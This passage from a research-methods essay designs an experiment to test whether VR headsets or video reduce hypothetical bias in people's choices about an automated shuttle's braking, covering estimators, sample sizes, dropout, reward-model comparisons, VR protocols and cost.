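A coin toss could give the margin a real consequence too. People would choose the margin before the toss decided whether they would ride in the shuttle or stand at the crossing, behind a barrier and out of the shuttle's reach. Those at the crossing would be safe, but the choice would still determine whether a heavy vehicle stopped a metre nearer to them or further away. The hypothetical question would have to describe the same coin toss so that both groups answered the same question.

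Researchers can only offer stops that are safe to carry out. A user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) showed people a robot's movements in simulation because a real robot needs a safety filter, and with the filter on, it only shows acceptable behaviour. Reward models calibrated on such data overrate behaviour that people reject. A developer who trained the shuttle only on choices from the track might likewise get a reward model that overrates terrible stops. The hypothetical questions should include some terrible stops, and researchers can then use the binding choices to check the answers about safe ones.

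### What the test estimates

The outcome is the share of choices that go to hard braking. The main estimate compares the gap between hypothetical and binding choices in the headset with the same gap in text:

**Change in bias = (headset hypothetical − headset binding) − (text hypothetical − text binding)**

The table uses the text figures from the earlier shuttle example and shows the results if the headset moved the hypothetical answers ten points closer to the binding ones.

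| Format | Hypothetical | Binding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Headset | 52% | 38% | 14 points |

The estimate is −10 points, which is an improvement because the gap in text was positive. If people reading text had chosen hard braking too rarely, the same −10 would mean the headset made the bias worse. Since nobody knows the direction of the bias, the researchers should commit in advance to comparing the sizes of the two gaps.

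They should also publish all four shares, because the estimate would be the same −10 points if the headset left the hypothetical share at 62% and raised the binding share to 48%.

People can also regret a binding choice, for example if they choose a stop at 3.5 m/s² without ever having felt one. In *Modelling the effect of travel experiences in modal choice using virtual reality* (Henríquez-Jara, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), participants chose a means of transport from a table, travelled in it virtually, and then saw the same table again and could change their choice. Shuttle passengers could also choose again after a real ride, and their second choice would determine how the shuttle brakes on a second ride. Comparing headset users' first choices with text readers' second choices would also help to show whether the headset informs people or persuades them.

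### How many people it needs

The required number of people follows from the standard error of the estimate:

1. If about half of the people in a group choose hard braking and each answers once, the variance of the group's share is 0.25/n, where n is the number of people in the group.
2. The estimate adds and subtracts four independent shares, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/n, or 1/n. Its standard error is 1/√n.
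3. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

**n = (2.8 / effect)²**

Detecting a reduction of 10 points takes 784 people per group, and a reduction of 5 points takes 3,136. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but ten answers from one person give less information than ten answers from different people, because someone who dislikes jolts will tend to choose gentle braking every time. If each person gives m answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of people is multiplied by (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.28.

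| Reduction to detect | Answers per person | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 10 points | 10 | 220 | 880 |
| 5 points | 10 | 878 | 3,512 |

Even an unlimited number of questions would only reduce the number of people needed per group from 784 to 157, so there is little point in tiring people with fifty pairs. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.5, the test would need about 430 people per group, so a pilot should measure it first. With fifty people per group, as in the yogurt experiment, and ten answers each, researchers could reliably detect only a reduction of about 21 points or more, which is nearly the whole bias in the example.

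The groups needn't be equal in size. If a participant who might ride costs four times as much as one who only answers questions, it is cheapest to make the question-only groups twice as large. With 165 people in each group that might ride and 330 in each of the others, the test would be as precise as with four groups of 220 and cost about 10% less.

Adding video takes two more groups of 220, bringing the total to 1,320 people. The extra groups are worth paying for because video may well be as effective as a headset for a question about braking. Steimle and colleagues compared an online video study, simulator studies and studies in a real vehicle. The real vehicle produced the same pattern of results as the video and the simulator for speeding up and slowing down, but a different pattern for sideways movement. A similar pattern doesn't guarantee similar shares, so the shuttle test would still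 need its own video groups.

### People who feel sick or stay away

Researchers should analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who take the headset off halfway through. Those people can finish the questions in text and still count as part of the headset group. This measures the effect a developer would get by choosing headsets for a survey, including any problems with the headsets. It also makes the effect harder to detect. If 10% of the headset group gave the answers they would have given in text, a 10-point reduction would shrink to 9 points, and each group would need about 270 people instead of 220.

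Fayyaz and colleagues excluded volunteers with motion sickness or vertigo, but two of the 76 who came still felt sick. Passengers prone to motion sickness may mind the jolts most, so the shuttle test should exclude only people for whom the ride would be medically unsafe.

No-shows are a bigger threat. Fayyaz and colleagues recruited more than 300 people and offered them up to A$60, but about a quarter attended. If people knew their group in advance, those assigned to ride who hate hard braking might stay at home. Everyone should therefore sign up for a session that may include a ride, and learn their group only after they arrive.

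### Why people should come back

A format that makes choices noisier can appear to reduce hypothetical bias. Suppose the headset halves the scale parameter, perhaps because people feel uncomfortable and want to finish, but doesn't change their preferences. Every share then moves closer to 50%, with the hypothetical share falling from 62% to 56% and the binding share rising from 38% to 44%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 12, so the main estimate would show half as much bias even though the headset only made people more careless.

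A second session a week or two later, in which people answer some of the same questions in the same format, can expose this. Repeated pairs could have done so in the robot experiment. They should include a few pairs in which one stop is clearly better, because carelessness shows most there. Someone who picks the better stop 88% of the time will give matching answers to a repeated pair 79% of the time. Halving the scale lowers that to 61%. The researchers can then fit a choice model with a separate scale for each format, and check whether the ratio of the weights on margin and braking also differs between formats.

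A second session would also show how well ten answers capture one person's preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in how much people cared about particular features of chatbot replies, but estimates for individuals reproduced poorly when based on few choices. The shuttle test might therefore estimate the town's preferences well but not those of a particular passenger. That would be acceptable for setting one braking rule for everyone, but not for a shuttle that adapts to each passenger.

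Not everyone will return for the second session. Of the 71 people in the first wave of the experiment by Henríquez-Jara and colleagues, 50 took part in the second and 45 in the third. The main estimate should therefore use only the first session, so that dropout doesn't distort it.

### One reward model for each format

Even if the headset reduces the bias, the developer still needs to know whether answers given in it produce a better reward model. The researchers would train one model on the hypothetical answers from each format, then test all three on binding choices by new people. These people should ride through both kinds of stop before choosing, without seeing the text, the video or the virtual scene first. Reading the text, for example, might give the model trained on text an unfair advantage.

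The three models should first learn from the same number of answers, to test whose answers are better. A second comparison should train each model on as many answers as the same budget would buy in its format, which would show developers which format to pay for. Training each model several times would show how much the results depend on chance.

The test can be fairly small if the researchers use only pairs on which the headset model and the text model disagree, because the other pairs can't show which model is better. The researchers can find the disagreements before anyone rides. If the headset model predicts 60% of the choices on those pairs correctly, about 194 choices, each from a different person, would give an 80% chance of detecting its lead. If the models disagree on 30% of all pairs, choosing pairs at random would take about 650 choices.

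A model that predicts single choices more accurately doesn't guarantee a better shuttle, because training can turn a small error in the rewards into behaviour the shuttle repeats consistently. As a last step, new passengers could ride shuttles tuned by each model, without knowing which is which, and say which one they would keep.

### A scene that other laboratories can check

Building a virtual street involves hundreds of decisions that a short report can't describe, from the height of the viewer's eyes to the sound of the brakes. In 2026, 41 researchers from more than 30 institutions published protocols for virtual reality research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to SKEMA's *Virtual reality* (2026). As DCU Business School's *How Virtual Reality Can Transform Behavioural Science* (2026) explains, the protocols come with an online checklist and cover three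 problems. Experiments often run only on particular hardware and software, laboratories brief participants and measure presence in different ways, and researchers rarely share their scenes.

To follow the protocols in the shuttle study, researchers would build the street with common software and publish the code and virtual objects under a licence that allows reuse. Every laboratory would give participants the same briefing, measure presence with the same questions, and apply the same rules for safety and accessibility. A passengers' group that thought the scene might favour the developer could then open it and move the virtual pedestrian.

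Sharing virtual scenes makes results easier to repeat, but it doesn't remove any bias in the scenes. If the virtual shuttle looks bigger than the real one, every laboratory that reuses it will repeat the error, and the similarity of their results will be falsely reassuring. The test should therefore use several scenes with different streets, pedestrians and times of day, preferably built by more than one team, and check how much the estimate varies between them.

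### The cost and reach of headsets and video

Recruiting people who already own headsets is cheaper than inviting people to a laboratory. For *Running virtual reality experiments online*, Kumle, Brazier and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people in under three days and paid them £8 each. They distributed the experiment through Steam, an online shop for computer games, which charged a £100 fee and required a 30-day wait before the first release.

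The sample was unusual, however. Of the 40 people who finished, 36 were men. More than 400 others accepted the task but dropped out without attempting it, many probably because they couldn't or didn't want to set up their equipment, and four more tried to take part but had technical problems. The researchers also lost part of the data from four of the 40 and excluded six who had completed too few trials. Recruitment is an old problem for such research, and was among the concerns that 46 researchers raised in a survey for *Extended Reality (XR) Remote Research* (2021).

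Video reaches more people, though not necessarily a representative sample of the public. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an online study in which 74 Americans watched videos of automated vehicles over several days for £3.80 each. About a third of them were women, compared with a tenth of the headset owners.

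At these rates, a group of 220 would cost £1,760 with headsets and £836 with video. The difference is small next to the cost of building the scene or hiring a track. The skewed sample could be a bigger problem. If men and women differed by 10 points in how often they choose hard braking, the estimate from a sample that is 90% male would be off by 4 points. Researchers could give the women's answers more weight, but then the answers of only four women would represent half the population.

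The main test should recruit all the groups from the same pool and bring everyone to the track. If some people answered online at home and others came in person, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the stakes from differences between the people. If the headset format passes the test, online headset studies could then collect more answers.

If a headset does reduce the bias, its price matters less than it seems to. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one share, and can afford either 10,000 text answers with a bias of 24 points or 100 headset answers with a bias of 14. The typical error combines the bias with the sampling error:

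**Typical error = √(bias² + 0.25/n)**

The error comes to about 24 points for text and 15 for the headset, even though text has a hundred times as many answers. If the headset doesn't reduce the bias, the text answers are slightly more accurate and far easier to collect. A reward model also has to learn about many situations at once, so 100 answers wouldn't be enough to train one.

### Behaviour that doesn't exist yet

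Researchers can't use a closed course when the machine hasn't been built, or when nobody could ethically carry out the choice. For such cases, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating the future technology, randomly assigning people to different versions of it, and measuring what they do as well as what they say. The simulations range from written descriptions, through pictures and virtual reality, to physical mock-ups such as the Mars Desert Research Station.

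No present behaviour can confirm the results, so Rahwan and colleagues ask whether they will hold once the technology arrives. They give three reasons why the results might not hold. The first, and the only one a headset can help with, is that people today may not react as future users will. The second is that the technology may turn out differently, as it did with nanotechnology, where early surveys asked about enhancing people's minds with tiny machines that never arrived. The third is that society may change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made care robots more acceptable.

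They therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as a small prototype, and effects that appear quickly and don't transform society as a whole. The shuttle easily meets these criteria, but an experiment on how people will feel about automated traffic after growing up with it does not, no matter how realistic the virtual street is.

Some choices can be binding years before an AI can safely carry them out. Rahwan and colleagues describe experiments in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, including one with a robot boss whose decisions came from the experimenters. A hidden nurse could similarly control a robotic lift. Patients would choose how fast it moves, and it would then lift them at that speed. Researchers could compare these choices with hypothetical ones made in a headset.

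A near miss can't be binding in this way. Researchers could instead publish a prediction from each format before the technology arrives, such as how many passengers will complain about a given way of braking. They could then compare each prediction with the complaints operators later receive. The predictions should be ranges, because Rahwan and colleagues warn that policymakers may fixate on a single number that is much less certain than it looks.

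Another worry is that an elaborate simulation may lead people towards the future its designers have in mind. Researchers can test for this by varying the simulated future, so that some people would use a lift that always works and others one that occasionally stops halfway. If a few harmless faults reverse people's preferences, the answers depend mainly on how reliable the designers assumed the machine would be, and no developer can know its actual reliability before building it.
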